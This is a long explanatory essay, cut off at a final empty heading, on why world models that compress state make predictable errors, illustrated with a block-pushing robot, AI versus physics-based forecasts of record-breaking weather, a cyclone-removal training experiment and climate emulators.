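# Do AI systems that rely on lossy world models make predictable errors?

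## What a lossy world model is and when its errors are predictable

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and, where there is an agent, from the agent's action. Engineers usually build one by training a neural network on records of what followed what, and use it to forecast or to let a machine try out actions before taking them. The idea predates these networks. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) recounts that the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms hold working models of the physical world in their minds. No world model describes everything, so all of them make mistakes. Whether anyone can predict those mistakes is harder to establish, and the answer depends on a few definitions.

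Suppose a robot arm pushes a wooden block across a table towards a painted mark. The state is everything about the table and the block that affects what happens next, and an action is one push, with a direction and a force. A policy is a rule that determines which push to make in each state. The robot earns a point when the block stops on the mark and loses a little for every push, and the total over a whole attempt is the return. A planner searches for the actions with the best predicted result. Here it runs many candidate pushes through the world model and chooses the one with the highest predicted return. To look ten pushes ahead, it feeds each predicted state back into the model, producing a chain of predictions called a rollout. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) uses "rollout" only for imagined sequences and calls a sequence from the real environment a trajectory.

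Some world models involve no agent. One example is a surrogate, a learned model that replaces a slower or more expensive simulator or experiment. A physics program might need an hour to compute every contact force in one push, and a surrogate network could learn to give nearly the same answers in milliseconds.

Many writers use the term more loosely and apply it to video generators too. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, objects that generating believable video does not by itself make a system a world model, because a robot needs to know what follows from a given action. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that predicting a plausible future does not show that the model responds faithfully to actions or that its predictions help anyone make decisions.

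### Lossy descriptions

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under finite computing resources. Such a compression is lossy when it gives two different states the same description. In symbols, φ(s) = φ(s′) for some s ≠ s′, where φ maps each true state to the description the model works on. Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, writes the same condition for physical simulation as Pu₁ = Pu₂ with u₁ ≠ u₂, where P is a projection onto the features that a coarse model resolves.

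Merging states is not always harmful. If the robot's camera records only shades of grey, a red block and a green one may look the same, but they also slide the same way. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives the exact requirement: any two states with the same description must give the same probabilities for the next description. Kemeny and Snell introduced this condition in 1960 and called it lumpability. A designer can always meet it by using a larger description.

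Now suppose that every block has a lead weight hidden in one end, and that the camera shows only the outside. A push at the middle makes the block swing 20 degrees towards its heavy end, either left or right. The two kinds of block look the same before the push but different after it, so lumpability fails. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal example, in which an abstraction merges states 2a and 2b although 2a leads to state 3 and 2b to state 4. What comes next then depends on the history as well as on the present description. Anyone who watched the previous push of a block knows which end is heavy, and a model that remembers earlier images could work this out too.

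A model without that memory can only average over the true states it has merged. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the transition out of a merged state as a weighted sum of the transitions out of the true states inside it. In a learned model, the weights come from the training distribution, meaning the cases the model learned from and how often each occurred. Suppose that 70 per cent of the blocks in the training data were heavy on the left.

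### Lost information and poor fit

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that scores each prediction against what happened. *WoW* (2025) describes mean squared error as a typical choice for world models. The prediction that minimises this loss is the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes compatible with what the model is given. The blocks turn 20 degrees left in 70 per cent of cases and 20 degrees right in the rest, so the conditional mean is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20, or 8 degrees to the left, although no block ever turns by that amount. With left as positive and error defined as outcome minus prediction, the error is +12 degrees in 70 per cent of cases and −28 degrees in the rest, and its average is 8.4 − 8.4 = 0.

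That zero is no accident of the numbers. Hansen, in *Econometrics*, a textbook, proves it in one line. Write x for the input, y for the outcome, m(x) = E[y | x] for the conditional mean and e = y − m(x) for the error. Then

E[e | x] = E[y | x] − m(x) = 0.

The proof requires only finite variances. It also gives a stronger result: E[h(x)e] = 0 for every function h of the input with finite variance, so no such function correlates with the error of the best squared-error predictor. Errors can still be larger for some inputs than for others, but their direction can't be predicted from the input.

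For any other predictor g, Hansen shows that

E[(y − g(x))²] = E[e²] + E[(m(x) − g(x))²].

The right-hand side separates two sources of error. E[e²] is the error due to lost information, which is 336 squared degrees for the blocks. The other term measures poor fit. A model that learned from a small batch in which only 60 per cent of blocks were heavy on the left would predict 4 degrees, and its expected squared error would be 336 + 16 = 352. More pushes of the same kind would remove the 16 but not reduce the 336. To reduce the 336, the robot needs a new measurement, such as a scale under each end of the block. *JUCAL* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb that more samples reduce uncertainty about the model, while more measured features per sample reduce the noise. Duraisamy makes the same distinction for fluids, where the averaged prediction is the best available answer under that loss and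 "not a training failure".

Poor fit has several causes. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, distinguish variability between training runs, the limits of a finite data set, and a family of functions too narrow to contain the right answer. They treat a change in the conditions of use separately. They also point out that what counts as noise often depends on the description. A die roll is random for a model that ignores the throw but, in principle, determined for one that tracks it. Researchers disagree over whether the error of a too-narrow family counts as irreducible. *Position* (2025) describes this dispute, including a strict reading that matches "lost information" above, in which error is irreducible only if no possible model could reduce it because the data lack the features.

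### Random, systematic and predictable error

Random errors average to zero over repeated cases, whereas systematic errors do not average to zero over a stated set of cases. Whether an error counts as systematic can therefore depend on the set. The best model's errors average to zero over all the blocks, but its error is −28 degrees on every right-heavy block.

Metrologists use the term "systematic error" a little differently. The international vocabulary of measurement that JCGM maintains defines it as the part of measurement error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats a measurement. The error and its causes may be unknown, and people can correct for a systematic error only if they know it. A narrower term is useful for errors that someone can act on, so a predictable error here means a systematic error whose sign, location or size someone can state before seeing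 the outcome.

Lossiness by itself makes a model's errors predictable only to people who have the lost information. A warehouse worker who lifts each block before the push knows which end is heavy and can predict the model's error to the nearest degree, but nobody can do this from the camera image alone. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) calls a forecast ideal relative to an information set if it makes the best possible use of that information. A model can be ideal relative to its image and still make errors that are obvious to a person with a scale.

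A model's probabilities also imply an estimate of its own error. If it gives a left turn a probability p, the implied expected squared loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at p = 0.7. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a separate program trained to forecast the loss from the same inputs can beat this estimate essentially only when the model is miscalibrated on some identifiable group of cases. For instance, the block might turn left in just half of a group to which the model assigned 70 per cent. An accurate error estimate does not imply useful predictions, since a model that always answers 0.5 incurs a squared loss of 0.25 whatever happens, exactly as it estimates, even if the answer is useless. A forecaster with information the model lacks can also beat the model's estimate. In the paper's medical example, a hospital that holds patients'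 histories can foresee failures of an X-ray model trained without them.

An observer may be able to predict the model's average error without running it, knowing only the loss function and the 70 per cent figure. Suppose the engineers had trained the block model on absolute error, for which the best prediction is the median. It would predict 20 degrees left for every block, and its errors would average 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−40) = −12 degrees. For the same reason, economists who test whether a forecaster's errors correlate with what the forecaster knew at the time must first establish whether the forecast was of the mean, the median or some other measure. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) warns that the standard test is informative only for forecasts of the mean.

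### How predictability gets back in

A model's errors average to zero if it predicts the exact conditional mean, the cases come from the training distribution, and they are grouped by the model's input. We can predict the direction of its errors only if at least one of these conditions fails.

When trials are sorted by outcome, even the best possible model can err in a consistent direction. It underestimated the right turn in every trial in which the block turned right. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases in which a perfect forecast gives the true mean of each outcome and an "extremist" forecast adds 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the perfect forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67, compared with 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5 per cent or so of outcomes, however, the extremist did better, with 1.61 compared with 2.12. The error in that group has a known sign, but no one can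 correct it in advance, because no one knows which cases belong to the group until the outcomes are known. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by predicted value instead.

Uneven data are a more serious problem because the average in the theorem weights cases by their frequency in the training data. If a new supplier sends equal numbers of left-heavy and right-heavy blocks, the true mean turn is zero but the model still predicts 8 degrees, so the average error is −8 degrees. The robot can also cause such a shift itself. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the dynamics of merged states can depend on the agent's policy, so a robot that starts fetching blocks from another shelf changes the weights without changing the physics.

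When a model has no training data from a region, an observer may know where its errors will fall but not their direction. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a clear example. A hidden coin determines the outcome in one region, but every training example comes from another region, where the outcomes are unrelated coin flips. More examples from the sampled region provide no information about the hidden coin, while one observation from the unsampled region reveals it. Young also proved that under some kinds of training, the disagreement among several networks shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. Engineers often use that disagreement to detect what the networks don't know.

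A model may also have learned a shortcut. Suppose the factory always glued a label to the heavy end. The network can then predict turns very well from the label, and nothing in the training data penalises it for ignoring weight. If someone then glues the labels to the light end, every prediction will have the wrong sign, and a person who knew about the labelling could have predicted that error.

The theorem no longer applies once the model predicts from its own predictions, even when the world stays the same. After one push, the rollout contains a block turned by 8 degrees, and the next prediction starts from there. Duraisamy describes the general problem, which is that the network trained on true states but now receives predicted ones as inputs.

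A planner's choice among candidate pushes can also introduce bias, even when the prediction errors average to zero across all the candidates. The planner compares hundreds of pushes and keeps the one with the best prediction, which favours pushes whose predictions are too optimistic. Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse.

### What counts as evidence

Patterns in past errors are easy to find, because there is nearly always some group of cases whose errors lean in one direction on average. Evidence that an error is predictable therefore requires a forecast. The forecaster must select cases using facts available before the outcome, state the sign or size of the error, and then test the claim on cases that were not used to form it.

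With the new supplier, the claim is that errors will average −8 degrees. Over 200 new pushes, the average error has a standard error of about 1.4 degrees, so a result near −8 would confirm the claim and a result near zero would refute it. A second check is to lower every prediction by 8 degrees, which should cut the expected squared error on the new blocks from 464 to 400. If a correction brings no improvement on new cases, it was fitted to noise. A claim only about where errors will be larger, such as on a stretch of table missing from the training data, is weaker but can be tested in the same way. That test should compare the claim with the model's own estimate of its error, since an observer who only repeats that estimate has predicted nothing new.

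## Averaged forecasts and record-breaking weather

Weather models are world models without an agent. They forecast a week or more ahead by rollout, a few hours at a time. Forecasters long relied on programs that solve the equations of physics. Neural networks that learn from past weather now match or beat those programs in average accuracy, using a fraction of the computing power. Researchers disagree about how well the networks forecast extremes, and much of the disagreement concerns the conditional mean.

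### Why averaging understates extremes

Many of these networks learned by minimising squared error, so at best they output the conditional mean. If a mass of hot air may either settle over a city next week or pass south of it, such a network forecasts something in between.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let Y be the number of degrees by which a day is warmer than normal for the place and season, and suppose that Y follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 4 degrees. Write Y = S + N, where S is the part that today's weather determines and N is the part it leaves open. The two are independent, and S accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. The ideal squared-error forecast is then S itself. Among days that turn out y degrees above normal, the average forecast is

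E[S | Y = y] = (Cov(S, Y) / Var(Y)) · y = 0.8y.

Days that end up 5 degrees above normal had an average forecast of 4 degrees above, and days that end up 10 degrees above had an average forecast of 8. The shortfall grows in proportion to how far the day is above normal, even though no better forecast exists under this loss function.

As with the right-heavy blocks, the shortfall comes from sorting by outcome, so nobody can correct it in advance. But the forecasts also contain too few extremes, and this error is predictable, because an observer can work out its sign and approximate size beforehand from the loss function and the predictable share of the variance. The forecasts have a standard deviation of 3.6 degrees, compared with 4 for the weather. Outcomes exceed 10 degrees on 0.62 per cent of days, but forecasts do so on only 0.26 per cent, which is about 42 forecast extremes for every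 100 that occur. If the predictable share drops to 50 per cent, the count drops to about 3.

### The test on records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for such errors in record-breaking weather. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model, to find the highest and lowest values from 1979 to 2017 for each grid cell and calendar month. They counted any later value beyond those limits as a record. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside the Antarctic. Each record is for one cell at one moment, so a single heatwave contributes many.

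The study compared three neural networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) computes from physical equations. Across all weather in 2020, the three networks had lower errors than HRES for wind, and GraphCast and FuXi also did for temperature at most lead times. For record heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the lowest root mean square error (RMSE) at almost all lead times, with the largest advantage at short ones. The networks forecast too few records. Their forecasts were too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold, and their bias grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. The HRES error was nearly constant for record cold, and HRES tended to underestimate record heat and wind only slightly.

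Zhang and colleagues infer that the networks have trouble extrapolating, as if a soft cap held each forecast near the most extreme value in the training data. The straight line alone isn't enough to show this, because averaging can produce one too. In the Gaussian example, averaging adds 0.2 degrees of bias for each extra degree of heat. A hard cap at the old record would produce a steeper line, adding a full degree of bias per degree, because the forecast would stay the same while the outcome rose. Averaging also cools the forecasts of ordinary hot days, whereas a cap has no effect below the old record.

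*Turning Up the Heat* (2025) provides some evidence on that second difference. It examined GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecasts of individual American heatwaves. Both models predicted temperatures that were too low for several heatwaves, in both the training years and the test years. A network doesn't need to extrapolate to an event in its own training data, so averaging is the more natural explanation for the errors in the training years. The sample is small, though, and Pangu-Weather's forecast was too warm in at least one case.

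The networks' training data can also include values similar to these records. A record for March in one cell may be an ordinary value for April in the same cell, or for March a few hundred kilometres away. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because similar weather had occurred elsewhere.

### An average against a single run

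Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison is between two different kinds of forecast. A network trained to minimise squared error estimates the mean of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES computes one physically consistent course of the weather, which may reach an extreme, overshoot it or miss it. On this view, a network's forecast understates extremes because it was trained to estimate the mean, and this is not evidence of a defect in the network.

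Scores depend heavily on the target. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and derived several forecasts from the same underlying weather state. Forecasts of the mean and the 90th percentile contained equal information, but the mean forecast had an RMSE of 7.58, against 12.46 for the percentile forecast. Under a score designed for the 90th percentile, the percentile forecast did better, with 1.43 against 2.58 (lower is better).

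Testing forecasts only on extremes also introduces the distortion that Lerch and colleagues named the forecaster's dilemma, which let their "extremist" beat a perfect forecast. In the Gaussian example, a forecaster who predicts 11.3 degrees above normal every day easily beats the ideal forecast on days more than 10 degrees above normal. The table also includes an ideal single run, S + N′, where N′ has the same distribution as N but is independent of it.

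| Forecast | RMSE, all days | RMSE, days above 10 degrees | Average forecast on those days | Days forecast above 10, per 100 that occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal mean | 1.8 | 2.8 | 9.0 | 42 |
| Ideal single run | 2.5 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Always 11.3 degrees | 12.0 | 1.2 | 11.3 | about 16,000 |

The second row supports only half of the objection. A single run forecasts the right number of extremes, so the difference in targets explains why the networks forecast too few. But on record-breaking days, the run falls just as far short on average as the mean does, and its error is larger. The random part of the run is unrelated to the random part of the outcome, so it doesn't bring the forecast closer to the record on average. This holds for any distribution, as long as the run and the mean use the same information and both are calibrated. Something else must therefore explain HRES's smaller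 errors on records.

One possible explanation for HRES's lead on observed records is that it forecasts too many records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third network, Aurora, on the records of 2022. For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast 152, GraphCast 60, Aurora 38 and Pangu-Weather 37. About 65 per cent of the heat records HRES forecast were false alarms, compared with 29 per cent of Aurora's. HRES generally came first in a test on observed records, which ignores false alarms. It came last at longer lead times under a score that also counts them. That score is biased too, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

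Exaggeration can't fully explain HRES's advantage. HRES forecast 95 cold records and 99 wind records for every 100 that occurred, which is close to ideal, and it still had the smaller errors on both.

### What happens when the network forecasts a distribution

If averaging causes the shortage of extremes, a network that doesn't average should forecast about the right number. Wessel and colleagues tested two that produce an ensemble, meaning a set of different forecasts for the same moment. WeatherGen is the operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, which turns random noise into possible weather states. WeatherNext 2 learned by minimising the continuous ranked probability score. For a forecast distribution F and an outcome y, that score is

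CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where the indicator 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. A forecaster minimises its expected value by stating the true distribution, so there is no reward for retreating to the middle.

The comparison forecasts were ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and a version of it that the researchers corrected statistically, using its errors in 2018 and 2019. All forecasts were for temperature over land in 2022. The record was again the ERA5 maximum from 1979 to 2017, this time for each cell, month and hour. The Brier score in the table is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, coded as 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not. The first two columns of figures are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers lead times from 12 hours to five days.

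| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records | Heat records forecast per 100 observed | Records hotter than every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | baseline | 68 | 39–45% |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 14% | 139 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 104–106 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 103 | 9–17% |

The middle column inverts the paper's occurrence ratios, which divide observed records by forecast ones and range from 0.72 for the corrected ensemble to 1.48 for the raw one. This column shows the clearest result, which is that both networks forecast nearly the right number of heat records, whereas GraphCast, which produces a single averaged forecast, predicted 60 for every 100 observed in the same year. The two studies pooled lead times and defined records slightly differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

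The last column deserves less weight. It covers only records that occurred, so it favours overforecasting in the same way as the tests that Wessel and colleagues criticise. The corrected physics ensemble forecasts far too many records but scores best or nearly best in this column.

The physics ensemble was also a weak benchmark in one respect, because its members were too similar to one another. ECMWF has since increased its resolution. An ideal single run and an ideal ensemble would forecast the same number of records on average, but HRES forecast about 152 heat records per 100 observed and the ensemble 68. On observed records, HRES was warmer than the ensemble's mean in more than 80 per cent of cases, whereas an ideal run would be warmer in about half. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to a single run not shrinking towards the mean, but independent scatter would put the run below the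 mean as often as above it. HRES and the ensemble evidently differed by more than random scatter, so the networks' better performance than the ensemble doesn't show that they outperformed HRES.

The results also depend heavily on which data are treated as the truth. The main results use ECMWF's own analyses, the estimates of current weather from which its forecasts start. In 2022 these contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but the two shared 317,268. When the researchers used ERA5 instead, the networks lost much of their lead, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score on records for forecasts three days ahead. The networks did better again when tested against data from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10 per cent at 72 hours and 19 per cent at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved it by 7 and 16 per cent. Even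 so, about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the networks' ensembles.

### What the forecast-conditioned check leaves standing

To address the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate check in which they selected cases by forecast instead of outcome. They kept those in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record, and HRES again had the lower error. Because this selection uses only information available in advance, an ideal mean should have a lower error than an ideal single run in these cases. The result therefore points to a real advantage for HRES that neither averaging nor the dilemma explains.

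The advantage applies to a narrow set of cases, those in which both models predicted a record. This selection leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to forecast, and those misses were the main complaint against it. It also leaves out every false alarm that only HRES raised. In the 2022 figures, HRES forecast 152 heat records for every 60 that GraphCast forecast, so a joint selection could keep at most 39 per cent of HRES's record forecasts.

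The check also doesn't isolate extrapolation. Engineers had fine-tuned the operational GraphCast on ECMWF's analyses from 2016 to 2021, and the operational forecasts in the study were for 2020, so the network had already trained on the test year's weather. If it still did worse than HRES, the novelty of the records is a poor explanation. The data used to score the forecasts may have favored HRES a little, since they came from the same forecasting system as HRES.

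A second way to set averaging aside is to measure how much information a forecast contains, whatever its scale. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converts each single forecast into a probability distribution, based on the outcomes that followed forecasts of similar size in the same place. A model that always forecasts 8 degrees when the outcome is 10 is therefore not penalized. For the records of 2020, the converted GraphCast forecasts beat those from HRES for every variable and lead time, including cold, wind, air pressure and rain. That test used ERA5 as the truth and a coarse grid. In the study of 2022 records, which used ECMWF's analyses and a finer grid, Biegert and colleagues found that HRES did best at short lead times and had no consistent advantage later. They attribute most of the differences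 between models to calibration and little to information.

HRES's short-range advantage is the part of Zhang's result that holds up best. HRES led by most at one or two days ahead, even though averaging should do less damage at that range, where more of the weather is predictable than at a week ahead. Finer resolution, a closer relation to the data used to score the forecasts, and better handling of unfamiliar states could all contribute to the lead, but these studies do not separate their effects.

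The conversion method also shows why information about records is hard to use in advance. The researchers fitted it to the same year they scored. If it is fitted only to past data, it gives every new record a probability of zero, because it can assign probability only to values that have already occurred. Correcting for unprecedented weather requires an assumption about values outside the past data.

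### Cold, wind and the question of what was new

Wessel and colleagues tested only heat, which may be the easiest case. The climate has warmed since the 1979–2017 reference period, so training on recent years exposes a network to conditions closer to today's heat records, but the warming does not help it forecast record cold.

The evidence on cold and wind records comes mostly from single forecasts. Biegert and colleagues report that in 2022 the three networks missed between 65 and 94 per cent of cold records, compared with 49 per cent for HRES. They missed 90 to 96 per cent of wind records, against 62 per cent for HRES, and forecast only 15 to 27 wind records for every 100 that occurred. Averaging could produce numbers like these, because local wind is hard to predict days ahead, and an averaged forecast contains far fewer records when less of the variation is predictable. The converted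 forecasts for 2020 suggest that GraphCast's output contained information about cold and wind records. But neither those forecasts nor the missed records show that a probabilistic network would assign such records the right probabilities. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts of very strong winds, above the 99.99th percentile, in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, the paper behind WeatherNext 2. Their model was more useful for decisions than GenCast, but the comparison did not include a physics-based ensemble or single out records.

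The training periods raise a further doubt. These studies count a value as a record if it exceeds everything up to 2017, even if the network was trained on later data. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained only on data up to 2017, so the 2020 records went beyond anything in their training data. But the GraphCast version used for the main 2020 results was trained on data up to 2019. According to Alet and colleagues, WeatherGen's forecasts for 2022 came from a model that Google had fine-tuned on data from 2016 to the start of 2022. A heat record from July 2022 may therefore have been no hotter than a day in 2019 that was already in that model's training data.

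WeatherNext 2's results are even more doubtful. Alet and colleagues used 2022 to choose the design of the research model, then trained the final version on data that included 2022 and tested it on 2023. Google lists the sources of training data for the operational version and offers its forecasts from 2022 onwards, but gives no training cut-off, so its 2022 results may come from a model trained on data from that year. WeatherGen's results do not have this problem and are nearly as good.

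### Dividing the error between loss and extrapolation

A clean test of the loss function would train one network twice on data ending in 2017, once with squared error and once with a probabilistic score, and compare the records each version forecasts in later years. None of these studies did that. The closest comparison is between GraphCast, which forecast 60 heat records for every 100 observed in 2022, and WeatherGen, which forecast about 105. Both networks had trained on recent years, so the difference mostly reflects the averaging. This suggests the loss function accounts for nearly all of the shortage of forecast heat records, at least when the records are not far beyond recent experience. The loss also accounts for the direction of the bias on records and its linear growth, though not necessarily its full slope.

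Extrapolation could explain some of the remaining errors, mainly those at short range and those on cold and wind. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic networks to have the same difficulty, since these networks learn from the same historical data. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out. They claim only that any such weakness did not make the networks worse than the physics ensemble at forecasting record heat in 2022. To measure extrapolation directly, researchers have to control a network's training data, for example by removing the strongest cyclones.

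## Gaps in the training data: cyclones and molecular forces

A training set may contain no examples of some kind of case, or too few to influence the fit much. These two situations are hard to tell apart in studies of record-breaking weather and in robot data with few failed actions. Two fields offer clearer evidence. Weather researchers have removed strong cyclones from a network's training data and then tested the network on such storms. Materials scientists can compute a reference answer for almost any arrangement of atoms, so they can measure a model's errors where its training data are sparse.

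### A weather model without strong cyclones

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the cyclone experiment. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. The experiment used FourCastNet, an NVIDIA network that predicts 20 atmospheric variables six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by rollout. The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level. Sea-level pressure is normally about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa), and a cyclone's lowest pressure falls as the storm intensifies.

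They prepared five versions of the ERA5 record for 1979 to 2015. The first was complete. From the second, they deleted every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale and a quarter of the data. From the third, a control, they deleted the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones. From the fourth and fifth, they removed strong cyclones only in the western Pacific and only in the North Atlantic, respectively. They trained five networks on each version from different random starting weights, 25 in all.

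The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, which the study defined as a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours. Forecasts started one day before and one day after each storm passed 988 hPa, each time from 51 slightly different estimates of the current weather. With five networks, this gave 5,100 forecasts per training set for each start time.

The networks with complete data and the control networks forecast the storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The networks without strong cyclones failed in a consistent way. When they started before the storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, they forecast that it would strengthen somewhat on the first day, then much more slowly, with its pressure barely falling below 980 hPa. When they started after that point, they forecast that the storm would weaken, back towards the pressures in their training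 data. Hurricane Lee of 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours, is typical. Almost all 255 forecasts from the complete and control networks reached Category 5 pressures, whereas every forecast from the networks without strong cyclones kept the pressure above 980 hPa for five days. Across all the storms, a few of those networks' forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

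The forecaster's dilemma applies here too, because the researchers chose storms that had reached Category 5. Comparison with the control networks avoids this problem. They had the same design, the same amount of data and the same test storms, so the missing cyclones must account for the difference in error. Someone who knew only the 988 hPa cut-off could have predicted the sign of the extra error and roughly its size, since forecast pressures were at least 10 hPa too high for storms that fell below 970 hPa. The test left out storms that passed 988 hPa and then weakened, for which a forecast of weakening would have been right, so the average error over all strong cyclones would be smaller.

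The usual scores do not reveal the problem. The networks trained without strong cyclones matched the others on global weather, tropical weather, the tracks of the test storms, and Category 1 and 2 cyclones. Their forecasts also gave no sign of the error, because they showed a plausible moderate storm.

### What carried over from other storms

The networks' training data still included low pressures, because the researchers had kept storms from outside the tropics, where pressure often falls below 988 hPa. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference in physics between these storms and tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from condensing water vapour and has its strongest winds near the centre, so low pressure and high wind are closely linked. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and many have low pressure with only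 moderate wind.

The networks trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean did much better in that ocean. They forecast that every tested storm would intensify, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, they did about as well as the networks trained on complete data. Their better performance is surprising because a network can infer a storm's location from the input and could have learned separate rules for each ocean. In a later summary of the work, Sun and colleagues mention that other weather networks can similarly forecast extreme rainfall amounts that are new to a region if those amounts are common elsewhere.

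To foresee this kind of error, an observer therefore needs to know whether the training data contain a physically similar event of that strength anywhere, not just in the local record. Even then, fewer examples may mean a weaker forecast. The western Pacific accounts for about 51 per cent of the strong cyclones that the researchers deleted worldwide and the North Atlantic for only about 9 per cent, so a network trained without the Pacific storms had far fewer left to learn from than one trained without the Atlantic storms.

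Physical constraints are a commonly proposed remedy, and the study tested one possible target. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds around a cyclone should approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around it, g gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. ERA5 storms obey this balance. The FourCastNet forecasts broke it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data had contained strong cyclones. Since the successful networks broke it about as badly as the failing ones, enforcing the balance might well leave the forecasts of unseen storms as weak as before.

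FourCastNet is an older network, and the experiment covers only one kind of event. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three recent probabilistic networks on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational networks improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a larger proportion near cyclones than across the globe. This is compatible with FourCastNet's failure, because the newer networks had strong cyclones in their training data. Learned models can therefore handle violent storms when they have examples, but this result doesn't show how the same designs would perform without them.

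### Warming that the data lack

Some groups use similar networks in place of climate models to simulate years or centuries. The training data for these networks often contain little or no warming. *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025) reports that an early version of ACE, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on a simulation that repeated the same yearly cycle of sea temperatures with fixed greenhouse gases. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) describes SamudrACE, which joins an ACE atmosphere to a learned ocean and was trained on a simulation with constant pre-industrial conditions. Any sustained warming is therefore outside the range of both models' training data.

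Holding back some years of data does not necessarily test for this. In *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, Gan Zhang (2026) tested two ACE emulators out of sample on hot days from 2001 to 2010. The emulators had been trained on the years from 1940 to 1995 and from 2011 onward. The climate of the test decade lay between those of the two training periods, so good results there are only weak evidence of how the emulators would perform in a warmer world.

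Changing one cause of warming at a time is a harder test. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) found that earlier versions of ACE respond unphysically when either sea temperature or carbon dioxide changes by a large amount and the other does not. They attribute this to the training data, in which the two rise and fall together.

For example, suppose that a land area warms by 1 unit for each unit of extra carbon dioxide and by 2 units for each unit of warming at sea, and that the two causes always increase equally in the training data. A network that assigns all 3 units to carbon dioxide fits the data perfectly, and so does one that assigns all 3 to the sea. If carbon dioxide then rises by 1 unit while the sea temperature stays fixed, the true warming is 1 unit, but the first network predicts 3 and the second predicts 0. An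 observer knows the emulator will go wrong here because the training data lacks this combination, but can't tell whether it will predict too much or too little warming without knowing how it divided the effect. The cyclone error had a known sign because the forecasts were drawn back towards a limit, and there is no such limit in this case.

Relatively little data can fill the gap once someone has identified the missing combination. Clark and colleagues mixed part of the old training data with new simulations in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide varied independently. The resulting network covered more kinds of change than two earlier ACE models combined and trained on fewer samples than either.

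Short forecasts seem to be less affected. Sun and colleagues cite Rackow and colleagues' finding that weather-forecasting networks keep relatively robust short-term skill under climate change. This is probably because a forecast for next week starts from air that is already warm, whereas a climate emulator has to predict the warming from its causes.

### The energy surface

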